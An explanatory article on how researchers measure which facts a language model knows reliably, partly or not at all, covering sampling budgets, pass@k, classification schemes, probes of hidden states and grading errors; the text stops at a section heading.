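# The essential and potential knowledge boundaries of language models, and what moves facts between them

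## What are the essential and potential knowledge boundaries?

The essential and potential knowledge boundaries are two limits on the facts that a language model can state without looking anything up. The essential boundary contains the facts that the model gets right almost every time someone asks. The potential boundary is wider and contains every fact that the model gets right at least once in a stated number of attempts. Facts between the two boundaries are partly known, so the model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The model never gives the correct answer for facts beyond the potential boundary, either because it never stored them or because an ordinary question does not retrieve them. The partly known facts attract attention because a better prompt or further training might make the model state them correctly every time.

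### How a model answers a factual question

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Facts enter the parameters as a by-product. A model that reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has in some sense stored a fact about France.

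Researchers test what a model's parameters hold by asking closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search engine. The answer depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated answers can differ. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

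Whether a model knows a fact is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on the wrong birthplace for a footballer and 9% on the right one. Greedy decoding will always return the wrong birthplace, so a test that takes one greedy answer per question will score the fact as unknown. Sampling will return the right birthplace about 9% of the time. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, sample 128 answers to each question and call the share of correct ones the fact's accessibility.

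*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* gives some reason to take such frequencies seriously. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model tested, the more often its most frequent answer to a question recurred, the more likely that answer was to be correct.

### Four facts and three regions

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model a plain question about each of four facts, samples 128 answers to each question, and counts the correct ones.

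Fact A is the author of a famous novel, and the model gives the right person 121 times. Fact B is the birthplace of a minor footballer. The model gives the right town 12 times, and most of its other answers are a larger town nearby. Fact C is the hall where a certain band first played. The model never gives the hall's name when asked, but it fills in the name correctly when given the opening of an encyclopedia article about the band, cut off just before the name. Fact D is the name of a village's first postmaster, which the model never produces in any test.

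| Fact | Correct out of 128 | Greedy answer | Other evidence | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121 | correct | also correct under other ordinary wordings | inside the essential boundary |
| B | 12 | wrong | none needed | between the boundaries: partly known |
| C | 0 | wrong | model completes the source passage | outside both boundaries, but encoded |
| D | 0 | wrong | model fails every test | outside both boundaries, with no sign of storage |

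A fact counts as essential only if the model returns it under greedy decoding, in most samples, and after ordinary rewording of the prompt. Fact A meets all three conditions despite its seven misses.

The 128 answers cannot separate fact C from fact D, so the example uses a different test, based on a method that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applied to facts from Wikipedia. A fact that passes such a test is an encoded fact. Whether it also counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses "knowledge" only for information that a model has abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training, and "memorization" for information still tied to a particular training text. By that definition, a model that remembers only the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized the sentence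 but does not know the fact. Fact C looks closer to memorization, because the model produces it only in its original context.

Completing a passage is one way to detect a fact beyond the potential boundary, and reading the model's internal states is another. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions for which 1,000 samples contained no correct answer, although a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input) ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate. Calling a fact "outside the potential boundary" therefore means that the model did not produce it in the test, and the parameters may still hold it.

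### What the boundaries depend on

Both boundaries depend on the model, the set of wordings, the decoding setting and the sampling budget, which is the number of answers the researcher draws.

Whether a fact like B is counted inside the potential boundary depends heavily on the number of draws. Twelve correct answers in 128 suggest a chance of about 9.4% on each draw. A researcher who stopped after eight independent draws would therefore miss B about 45% of the time, or (116/128)⁸, and leave it outside the boundary. Fifty draws would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the correct answer has a chance of 1 in 500, even 128 draws will miss it about 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a score of 0 out of 128 as a sign that an answer is hard to draw out, and warn against reading it as proof that the fact is absent.

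A larger sampling budget also lets in lucky guesses, because some questions have few plausible answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that models often give the most common answer for a type of question, such as red when asked for a colour, and can guess a nationality from the look of a name. Enough draws will produce a correct country or colour for almost anything. One or two correct answers in 128 are therefore weak evidence, and Yang and colleagues left such facts out when they compared kinds of training example because they could not tell them from sampling noise. The potential boundary is less certain than the essential one, since sampling can miss some facts and include lucky guesses.

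The wording of a question also shifts the boundaries. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, an open model, on facts with several phrasings each. With the same parameters, the model answered 34% correctly when they picked one phrasing at random, and 55% when they counted a fact as correct if any phrasing got the right answer.

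The decoding setting has a similar effect. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable answers, so for fact B the model would almost always name the larger town instead of the right birthplace. Each further round of training also produces a new model with its own boundaries. Comparing the boundaries before and after training is meaningful only if the wordings, decoding setting and budget stay fixed.

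### Other names for the same regions

The literature has no standard names for the essential and potential boundaries. Some papers draw only one boundary. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) separates the questions a model can answer confidently from those it cannot. *BARREL* (2025) describes the knowledge boundary as the extent of what a model "possesses or can reliably recall". Those are two quite different limits, because a model possesses both facts B and C but recalls B unreliably and cannot recall C.

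Yin and colleagues define three regions by which phrasings of a question get a correct answer. The model answers correctly under every phrasing for prompt-agnostic knowledge, under only some for prompt-sensitive knowledge, and under none for unanswerable knowledge. These regions are similar to the three used here but don't match them exactly, because Yin and colleagues count an answer as right only when its probability passes a threshold of more than one half. Fact B, at 9%, would be unanswerable under their definition unless another phrasing raised its probability above that threshold.

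The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) builds on that scheme with three boundaries. The outward boundary encloses what a model gets right under every tested phrasing, and is close to the essential boundary. The parametric boundary encloses what at least one possible phrasing would bring out. It is wider than the potential boundary and cannot be fully measured, because nobody can try every phrasing. The universal boundary encloses everything people know and can express as a question and answer.

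*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studies how a model learns the identifiers of medical and genetic terms. It defines a model as having "latent knowledge" of a term if at least one of 50 samples is correct. Taken literally, this definition covers everything inside a potential boundary with a budget of 50 samples, including terms the model knows well.

Calderon and colleagues use "potential knowledge" differently, to mean the facts that a model knows either with or without reasoning (writing intermediate text before it answers). They count a fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on each of four questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. A partly known fact like B falls outside their potential knowledge unless reasoning raises it to that standard, whereas one correct sample, even a lucky one, would put it inside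 the potential boundary.

### Why the distinction matters

A model gets facts B, C and D wrong on an ordinary test, but they call for different remedies. If the parameters do not hold a fact, the developer can pretrain on more data, build a larger model, or supply a document that contains the answer along with the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* shows that, on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved Wikipedia passage per question did better than a much larger version of GPT-3 without retrieval. For popular entities, though, misleading passages sometimes made large models less accurate. Adding documents to every question is therefore a poor remedy when the model already holds the answer.

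Fact B needs a different remedy because the right town already has some probability, which must rise above the wrong town's. A different prompt or some reasoning might do that without changing the parameters. Fact C may also be a problem of access, though a harder one. Calderon and Yona (2026) make a similar practical distinction in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary written for Google Research. They suggest larger models and more data for facts that a model never encoded, and possibly better use of what is already there for facts that it did encode.

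The other way to improve access is post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It has three main forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. For fact B, the training text would simply contain the right town.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, here the right town over the larger one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO).
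- Reinforcement learning (RL), in the sense relevant here, has the model produce its own sampled answers and rewards the correct ones. It can work on fact B directly because the right town turns up about once in eleven attempts. Fact D offers it nothing to reward.

Training a model on a fact would teach it that fact, so a harder test is whether training on some facts makes the model more reliable on other facts that it partly knows and that were not in the training data. Research on model internals gives a first hint that it could. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared models before and after post-training and found that they stored facts in the same places. This is consistent with the idea that post-training mostly changes access to knowledge, but doesn't establish it, because the paper also found new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones.

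### The question sets

Experiments on these boundaries draw on a few public question sets again and again.

- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- Natural Questions, which *Natural Questions* (2019) introduced, consists of real, anonymized queries to Google's search engine.
- EntityQuestions, from Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turns facts of 24 types from the database Wikidata into simple questions such as where a given person was born.
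- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has about 14,000 questions, also from Wikidata, on subjects that range from famous to obscure.
- SimpleQA, from Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short questions, each of which at least one of four OpenAI model answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, got wrong while the set was in preparation.

The first three were originally made for systems that read or search documents, but closed-book experiments omit the documents. The sets also differ greatly in difficulty. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 64% of the questions in TriviaQA, 30% in Natural Questions, 24% in PopQA and 5% in SimpleQA, with greedy decoding and no extra training. A method that recovers partly known facts has far more of them to recover in some of these sets than in others.

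## How do researchers decide which side of a boundary a fact falls on?

Most rules for placing a fact specify what counts as success on a single prompt, such as a correct greedy answer or a probability above some threshold, and how many prompts must succeed. A fact falls within the inner boundary if every prompt succeeds, and within the outer boundary if at least one does.

A fact must meet the test under all wordings to fall in the inner region, but under at least one to fall in the outer region, so testing more wordings pushes the boundaries apart. If a researcher adds 45 wordings to an initial five, the inner region can only lose facts and the outer region can only gain them, even though the model has not changed.

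### Definitions that vary the wording

Yin and colleagues define their three regions with P(a | q), the probability that a model gives answer a to question q, and a threshold ε of more than 0.5 and at most 1:

- Prompt-agnostic knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for every wording q.
- Unanswerable knowledge: P(a | q) < ε for every wording q.
- Prompt-sensitive knowledge: everything else.

If the threshold is above one half, greedy decoding must return any answer that meets it. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the product exceeds one half, each token's probability does too. Greedy decoding can also return an answer with a probability of only 20% if every alternative is less likely.

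The threshold also has a drawback because P(a | q) is the probability of one exact string. A model that assigns 45% to "New York City" and 45% to "NYC" is right nine times out of ten, but neither string passes the threshold.

These definitions cover every wording, but Yin and colleagues tested only the few phrasings that came with each dataset and those found by an automated search for better prompts.

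The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* makes the gap between possible and tested wordings part of the definition. It writes Q for all the question-and-answer pairs that could express a fact, and Q̂ for the subset that somebody has tested. This gives four types of knowledge:

- Prompt-agnostic known: P(a | q) > ε for every pair in Q̂.
- Prompt-sensitive known: P(a | q) > ε for at least one pair in Q, and P(a | q) < ε for at least one pair in Q̂.
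- Model-specific unknown: P(a | q) < ε for every pair in Q.
- Model-agnostic unknown: Q is empty, because no human knows the fact.

The outward boundary encloses the prompt-agnostic facts. The parametric boundary adds the prompt-sensitive ones, and the universal boundary adds the facts that people know but the model lacks. The survey criticises Yin and colleagues for considering only one particular model's knowledge, and it uses the universal boundary to address this.

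The distinction between Q and Q̂ matters more, though, when researchers are placing a single fact. One successful wording is enough to show that the fact lies inside the parametric boundary, but it could still lie inside after any number of failures.

### Definitions that vary the examples and the draw

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a scheme that keeps the question fixed and changes the worked examples before it. Each prompt opens with four solved questions of the same type, so a question about one person's birthplace follows four answered questions about other people's birthplaces. For every fact, they drew ten random sets of examples. With each set, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers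 per fact.

They then calculated P_Correct, the share of correct answers, separately for the ten greedy answers (T = 0) and the 160 sampled ones (T > 0). The table shows the four categories and the share of EntityQuestions in each for Google's PaLM 2-S model.

| Category | Condition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) is between 0 and 1 | 23% |
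| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0, but P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 | 17% |
| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 for greedy and sampled answers alike | 36% |

By this rule, 40% of the facts were partly known. HighlyKnown is close to the essential region but a little easier to enter, because it doesn't require a majority of sampled answers or success when the question is rephrased.

A later check supported the Unknown category. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other facts, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. When they used fewer than ten sets of examples to sort the questions, accuracy in this category was higher, which suggests that a smaller test would have labeled some facts Unknown that the model could still produce. However, sorting the whole dataset this thoroughly took more than 15 million runs of the model.

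### Boundaries based on entropy

Wang and Lu draw their boundary without checking the answer at all. They use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is zero when a single word has all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely. Wang and Lu had a second model generate questions and scored more than 2,000 responses. Most scores fell into two clusters, so they placed a question inside the boundary if its response scored 40 or less and beyond it if the response scored 170 or more. About 20% of the questions fell between these thresholds.

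The formula doesn't include the right answer, so it measures only confidence. A model that puts 60% on the wrong town and 9% on the right one has the same entropy as a model with those two numbers swapped. Confidence does carry some information about correctness, since Wei and colleagues found that a model's more frequent answers are more often right, but a fact the model is confidently wrong about is still counted as inside the boundary.

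High entropy is also ambiguous. Wang and Lu place the question "Are there limits to human creativity?", which scored 211, beyond the boundary. But that question has many reasonable answers, so a wide spread of probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a fact.

Response length probably affects the score too. The entropy of one token cannot exceed about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, so scores near 200 must be sums over many tokens, and a long response would score higher than a short one just because it has more of them.

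### One fact under five schemes

The classification of Fact B, the footballer's birthplace, depends heavily on the choice of scheme. The model gives the right town in 12 of 128 samples and usually names a larger town nearby.

| Scheme | Inner condition | Outer condition | Where fact B lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic, prompt-sensitive, unanswerable | probability above ε for every wording | probability above ε for at least one wording | unanswerable, or prompt-sensitive if another wording passes |
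| Outward, parametric and universal boundaries | above ε for every tested wording | above ε for at least one possible wording | outside the outward boundary; possibly inside the parametric one |
| SliCK | correct greedy answer with all ten sets of examples | at least one correct answer in 170 | WeaklyKnown, or MaybeKnown if some examples change the greedy answer |
| Entropy | score of 40 or less | none; 170 or more counts as beyond | wherever the spread of probability puts it, whether or not the town is right |
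| Essential and potential boundaries | correct by greedy decoding, in most samples and across ordinary wordings | at least one correct answer within the budget | partly known |

The SliCK verdict is not obvious, because SliCK samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that each town's name is a single token, the right town has a probability of 9.4%, the wrong town has 60%, and many minor answers share the rest. The right town's probability then drops to about 2.4%. If the worked examples don't change the probabilities, 160 draws would still produce the right town at least once about 98% of the time, but a right answer that started with a lower probability could easily never appear.

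The same model with the same probabilities can therefore count as knowing fact B in one paper and not knowing it in another. Shares of "known" and "unknown" facts from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same rule.

### How the outer boundary grows with the number of draws

The usual measure for the outer boundary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Let p be the chance that a single draw is correct. Each draw is then wrong with a chance of 1 − p, and k independent draws are all wrong with a chance of (1 − p)^k. So:

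pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For fact B, with p at about 0.094, pass@8 is about 0.55 and pass@32 about 0.96.

Researchers don't know p itself. They know only that c of n samples were correct, and simply putting c/n into the formula gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. The reason is that pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so a run of bad luck in the sample lowers the estimate by more than an equal run of good luck raises it. The standard estimator, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) writes out, avoids this bias:

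pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the budget k cannot exceed n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. For fact B, with n = 128 and c = 12, the estimator gives 0.556 for k = 8 and 0.974 for k = 32, compared with 0.545 and 0.957 from the simple formula. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group contains a correct answer, so the estimate is 1.

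Researchers average pass@k over the questions in a dataset to describe a model's performance on the whole set. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) do this with 100 samples per question and treat the resulting curve as a measure of the limit of what a model can recall.

Average pass@k at a single value of k can hide how a model's correct answers are spread across questions. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond Pass@k*. One model answers every question correctly half of the time. Another always answers half of the questions correctly and never answers the rest correctly. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@8 is 99.6% because it partly knows every fact, while the second has no partly known facts and stays at 50% at every k. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of knowledge in model parameters, notes that pass@k also ignores how a model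 distributes probability across its responses. Reporting pass@k for several values of k, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* does from 1 to 256, recovers some of the information that a single value leaves out.

### What zero correct answers mean

A score of 0 out of 128 is consistent with a p as high as about 2.3%, the 95% upper limit. If the true chance is p, all 128 draws miss with probability (1 − p)^128, which equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/128). A fact with a higher chance than that would have turned up at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, so the 1,000 samples per question in *Inside-Out* lower it to about 0.3%.

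Many retrievable facts could have a per-draw probability below the 2.3% ceiling. If a model gives the right answer on 0.5% of draws, 128 draws will miss it about 53% of the time, but 256 draws will include it at least once about 72% of the time (a pass@256 of about 0.72).

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows how often this happens, although with reasoning problems instead of facts. It took problems that a model had failed on every attempt in an earlier batch, and used 1,280 new answers to each one to estimate that a fresh batch of 128 would solve about 19.5% of them. The proportion may well differ for facts, since a reasoning problem offers several routes to the right answer. But any set of questions selected for zero hits will include some that the model missed by chance.

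With an open model, researchers can compute P(a | q) without sampling. *Inside-Out* does this by feeding the model the correct answer and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works even for an answer that would appear once in a million draws. However, researchers must list every acceptable form of the answer, and the method is hard to apply to a model that reasons first, because the answer's probability then depends on the intermediate text.

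*Inside-Out* also checked how much probability its samples had missed. When Mistral-7B, another open model, answered questions about authors, the last 200 of 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. So drawing many more samples would have found few other answers with much probability.

### When one correct answer is luck

The opposite error is to count a guess as knowledge. Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened. The model has stored nothing about the date, but it can narrow the answer to 40 plausible years from the type of bridge. If the model guesses evenly among those years, p is 1/40 and pass@128 is 1 − (39/40)^128, or about 0.96, so almost every fact of this kind would fall within the potential boundary by luck. A fact that the model did store but retrieves only 0.5% of the time would fall within it less than half as often.

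Dragoi and colleagues observed the same effect in mathematics. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values. An ordinary instruction-following model with no extra training on such problems reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts per problem. They argue that pass@k at large k mixes ability with chance whenever there are few possible answers.

The SliCK data also suggest some guessing. Of the questions about what type of music an artist plays, 71% were partly known (MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown), compared with 35% of the questions about whom a person married. Only 3% of the music questions were HighlyKnown. A few common genres cover a great many musicians, so the model probably guessed some of the partly known genres.

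One remedy is to compare the model with a baseline that doesn't know the individual fact. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by how common they were in the training set and tried them in that order. On EntityQuestions, this baseline covered about as many questions as repeated sampling from a model, or more, with a much smaller budget. A high pass@k on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless it clearly exceeds the baseline's score.

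False facts can serve as a baseline too. Yin and colleagues tested LLaMA2 on invented statements that it could not have learned as true. When asked plain questions, the model gave the false answer for 1.3% of them under one random phrasing and for 3.3% under at least one phrasing, so the extra phrasings added little spurious knowledge. When asked to judge whether a statement was correct, it accepted 36% of the false facts under at least one phrasing, compared with 44% of the true facts in another dataset. An outer boundary based on true-or-false questions would therefore largely reflect the model's tendency to agree.

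Another remedy is to choose facts that are hard to guess. *Inside-Out* sorted the 24 relations in EntityQuestions by whether the answer has many possible values and whether it has one clear level of detail. A national capital can be guessed from only about 200 options, while a spouse could be any of billions of people. The study kept four relations that met both conditions: spouse, author, manufacturer and record label. Birthplace is hard to guess but doesn't have one clear level of detail, because a town, a region and a country can all be correct.

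A researcher can also require more than one correct answer. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is at least τ. They prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 128, about 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 2%, which explains why pass@128 is so sensitive to guessing. In their tests on five types of mathematics problem, the model without extra training had at least a 20% chance of answering correctly on about 15% of the problems, but at least an 80% chance on only 1.1%.

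In the bridge example, requiring at least eight correct answers out of 128 would admit the guesser only about 1.5% of the time and would keep Fact B, which has 12. But the rule would also exclude the stored fact that has a 0.5% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt, so a minimum hit rate makes the potential boundary smaller but more trustworthy.

Strict requirements filter out lucky guesses well when a model guesses independently each time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has about one chance in ten million of being right in all ten trials, but about an 89% chance of being right at least once. But models often guess consistently. A model that answers "red" to every question about colour will be right every time about a red object, and will pass any minimum hit rate.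 Lucky guesses of this kind can be counted as knowledge even within the essential boundary, and only a baseline or a better choice of questions will reveal them.

### Errors in grading

All of these counts depend on a program that checks whether each answer is correct. Wrongly rejecting answers distorts the inner boundary most, because nearly every answer must pass for a fact to fall inside it, while wrongly accepting them distorts the outer boundary most, because one passing answer is enough.

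The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference answer, sometimes after minor tidying. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that exact match had rejected in the SliCK study. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. These counts don't show what share of correct answers exact match misses, because most rejected answers are wrong under any grader. *Inside-Out* measured this and found that exact match recognised only 19% to 40% of correct answers, depending on the relation.

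*Inside-Out* used a language model to judge whether answers were correct, with step-by-step instructions for each relation. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. They found no correct answers that the model had rejected, and estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Even a judge this good can distort the outer boundary. For questions about spouses, it accepted about one in every 2,400 wrong answers. If such errors were independent, a model that never gave the right name would still get at least one wrong answer accepted about 5% of the time in 128 draws, and about 34% of the time in 1,000. The real effect is smaller because the same wrong name recurs and tends to get the same verdict. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the general point that drawing more answers does not lower the chance that an automatic checker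 accepts a wrong one.

Both kinds of error can affect Fact B, because a birthplace can be given at different levels of detail. If the footballer's home town is now a suburb of the larger town that the model keeps naming, a strict grader will reject most of the 128 answers, and the fact will count as partly known. A lenient grader will accept them, which may put the fact inside the essential boundary.

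## Are facts a model never states missing or only out of reach?

Models store some of the facts they never state and lack others, and the split depends heavily on the model. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *Inside-Out* found signs that the model stored the correct answer in roughly one in eight cases where 1,000 samples did not contain it. Calderon and colleagues tested much larger models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the parameters held nearly all of them, including many that the models could not state reliably.

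Both results depend on a test other than an ordinary question. Such a test may help the model reach the answer, so that a guess looks like a stored fact. A failed test also doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because a different test might have found it.

### What a probe finds in the hidden states

*Inside-Out* starts from the idea that a model that knows a fact should rate correct answers above wrong ones. Each question has a set of correct answers (different ways to write the right one) and a set of plausible wrong answers, and a scoring function S gives every answer a number. Knowledge, K, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the scores put in the right order:

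K = (pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs)

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which the paper calls perfect knowledge.

The scores can come from the model's outputs or from its internal activity. The researchers tried three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, P(a | q); the same probability adjusted for the answer's length; and P(True), the probability the model puts on the verdict "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states, the numbers the model's layers compute while producing an output. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every output score.

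The experiment covered about 1,700 questions and three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They had to add it for 64% of the questions. All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions.

The probe gave a higher K than every output score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score. Llama's gap was small because P(True) often identified correct answers that Llama was unlikely to generate.

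One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2%, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. P(a | q) scored the correct candidate higher in three of them, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

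In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples. This figure includes the Volvo question, where the model never produced "Volvo Buses" but did produce "Volvo", so the fact was inside the potential boundary. A stricter count includes only questions where no sample was correct in any form and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. These make up 7.2% of all questions, or about 13% of those without a correct sample. For the other 87%, this probe gave no such clear sign that the model stores the answer, though a better probe might.

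These facts also limit how much repeated sampling can help. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and having the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answers missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain therefore came from answers that the probe could identify but the model did not generate.

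### Does the probe read the fact?

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn a pattern in them instead of detecting a fact stored in the model. For instance, a product's name often includes its manufacturer's name. A probe that learned this pattern would favour "Volvo Buses" for the Volvo B58 even if the model had stored nothing about who built the bus.

Besides using only relations that are hard to guess, the researchers kept the test questions out of the probe's training set. For marriages, they also made sure that no training question about one spouse could reveal the answer to a test question about the other. The wrong candidates were the model's own answers, so the probe had to reject plausible names.

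They also trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to tell which questions are easy for the model, which wouldn't help it rank answers to a single question.

These controls don't rule out that the probe used regularities within a relation, because it was trained and tested on the same four relations. The form of the answers may also have helped the probe. Every correct training answer matched the reference text exactly, whereas the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual outputs more likely. The probe could partly have learned to score tidy, standard names higher, like the reference answers added during the test. But a preference for probable answers cannot explain the 7.2%, since all of those answers were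 very improbable.

The 7.2% also includes any cases where the added answer ranked first by luck. If scores were random, this would happen one time in five with four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and about once in 200 questions with 200 distinct wrong candidates.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a probe can overstate how much knowledge a model hides unless it is compared with the model's own output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, while the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model always scored "yes" higher than "no", but usually by more when the conclusion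 was valid. Adjusting a single threshold for how large the gap had to be raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

This explanation doesn't easily apply to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and a constant bias towards "correct" doesn't change that order. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models generate their answers freely, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on the hidden states. *Inside-Out* compared its probe with the model's output scores and had no baseline that used only the text, so it's unclear how much of the 40% gap such a baseline would close.

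A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mainly detected whether a sentence was affirmative or negative, and probes for different factual tasks agreed only in later layers. So a probe can separate true from false statements in one test for reasons that have little to do with truth, although telling affirmative from negative sentences would not help with a list of names.

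### Correct answers among the top tokens

Another test, which takes less compute, examines the tokens that a model nearly chose. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed Hits@k in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* It measures the share of questions for which one of the k most probable tokens matches the correct answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, they report that Llama-3-8B's score rose from 17.2% at k = 1 to 57.9% at k = 5. They conclude that the model stores far more knowledge than its answers show.

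The numbers don't support so large a gap. For the same model at k = 5, the paper's appendix reports 48.3% for the most popular entities, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least popular, and no average of these could reach 57.9%.

The matching rule is also loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "San" is a hit for Santiago even if the model was about to write "San Salvador". At k = 100, Llama-3-8B scored 87.1% on the least popular entities, and a version with almost nine times as many parameters scored 87.9%. The smaller model's score seems more likely to come from chance matches than from nearly complete knowledge of obscure entities.

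Tao and colleagues ran a second test that gives better evidence about usable knowledge. Their prompt had told the model to reply "unsure" if it didn't know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative. They removed "unsure" and similar tokens and had the model continue from the most probable remaining token. On the most popular entities, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 9.8% to 13.6%. The largest gain was for Llama-3-70B, from 11.2% to 23.0%. The "unsure" replies were evidently hiding some correct answers, but far fewer than Hits@5 implies.

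The exact first token of the correct answer is better evidence. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models that token and let them finish the answer, using only questions whose answers had at least two tokens. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The cue worked in about two-thirds of cases where the correct token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and in fewer than a third of cases where it had ranked below the top thousand. So finding the exact first token among a model's top five choices is a fair sign that the model can complete the answer.

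Completing an answer from its first token is a weaker sign that the model stored the fact, because the token also carries information. Someone told that a playwright's name begins with "Shakes" can supply the rest. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same answer type and similar prior probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, so they had stored some knowledge beyond what the cue supplied. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy hardly improved, because the models ranked their own wrong openings higher.

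These experiments start with facts that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding. Repeated sampling would probably produce many of these facts, which would make them partly known rather than beyond the potential boundary.

### Completing the source passage

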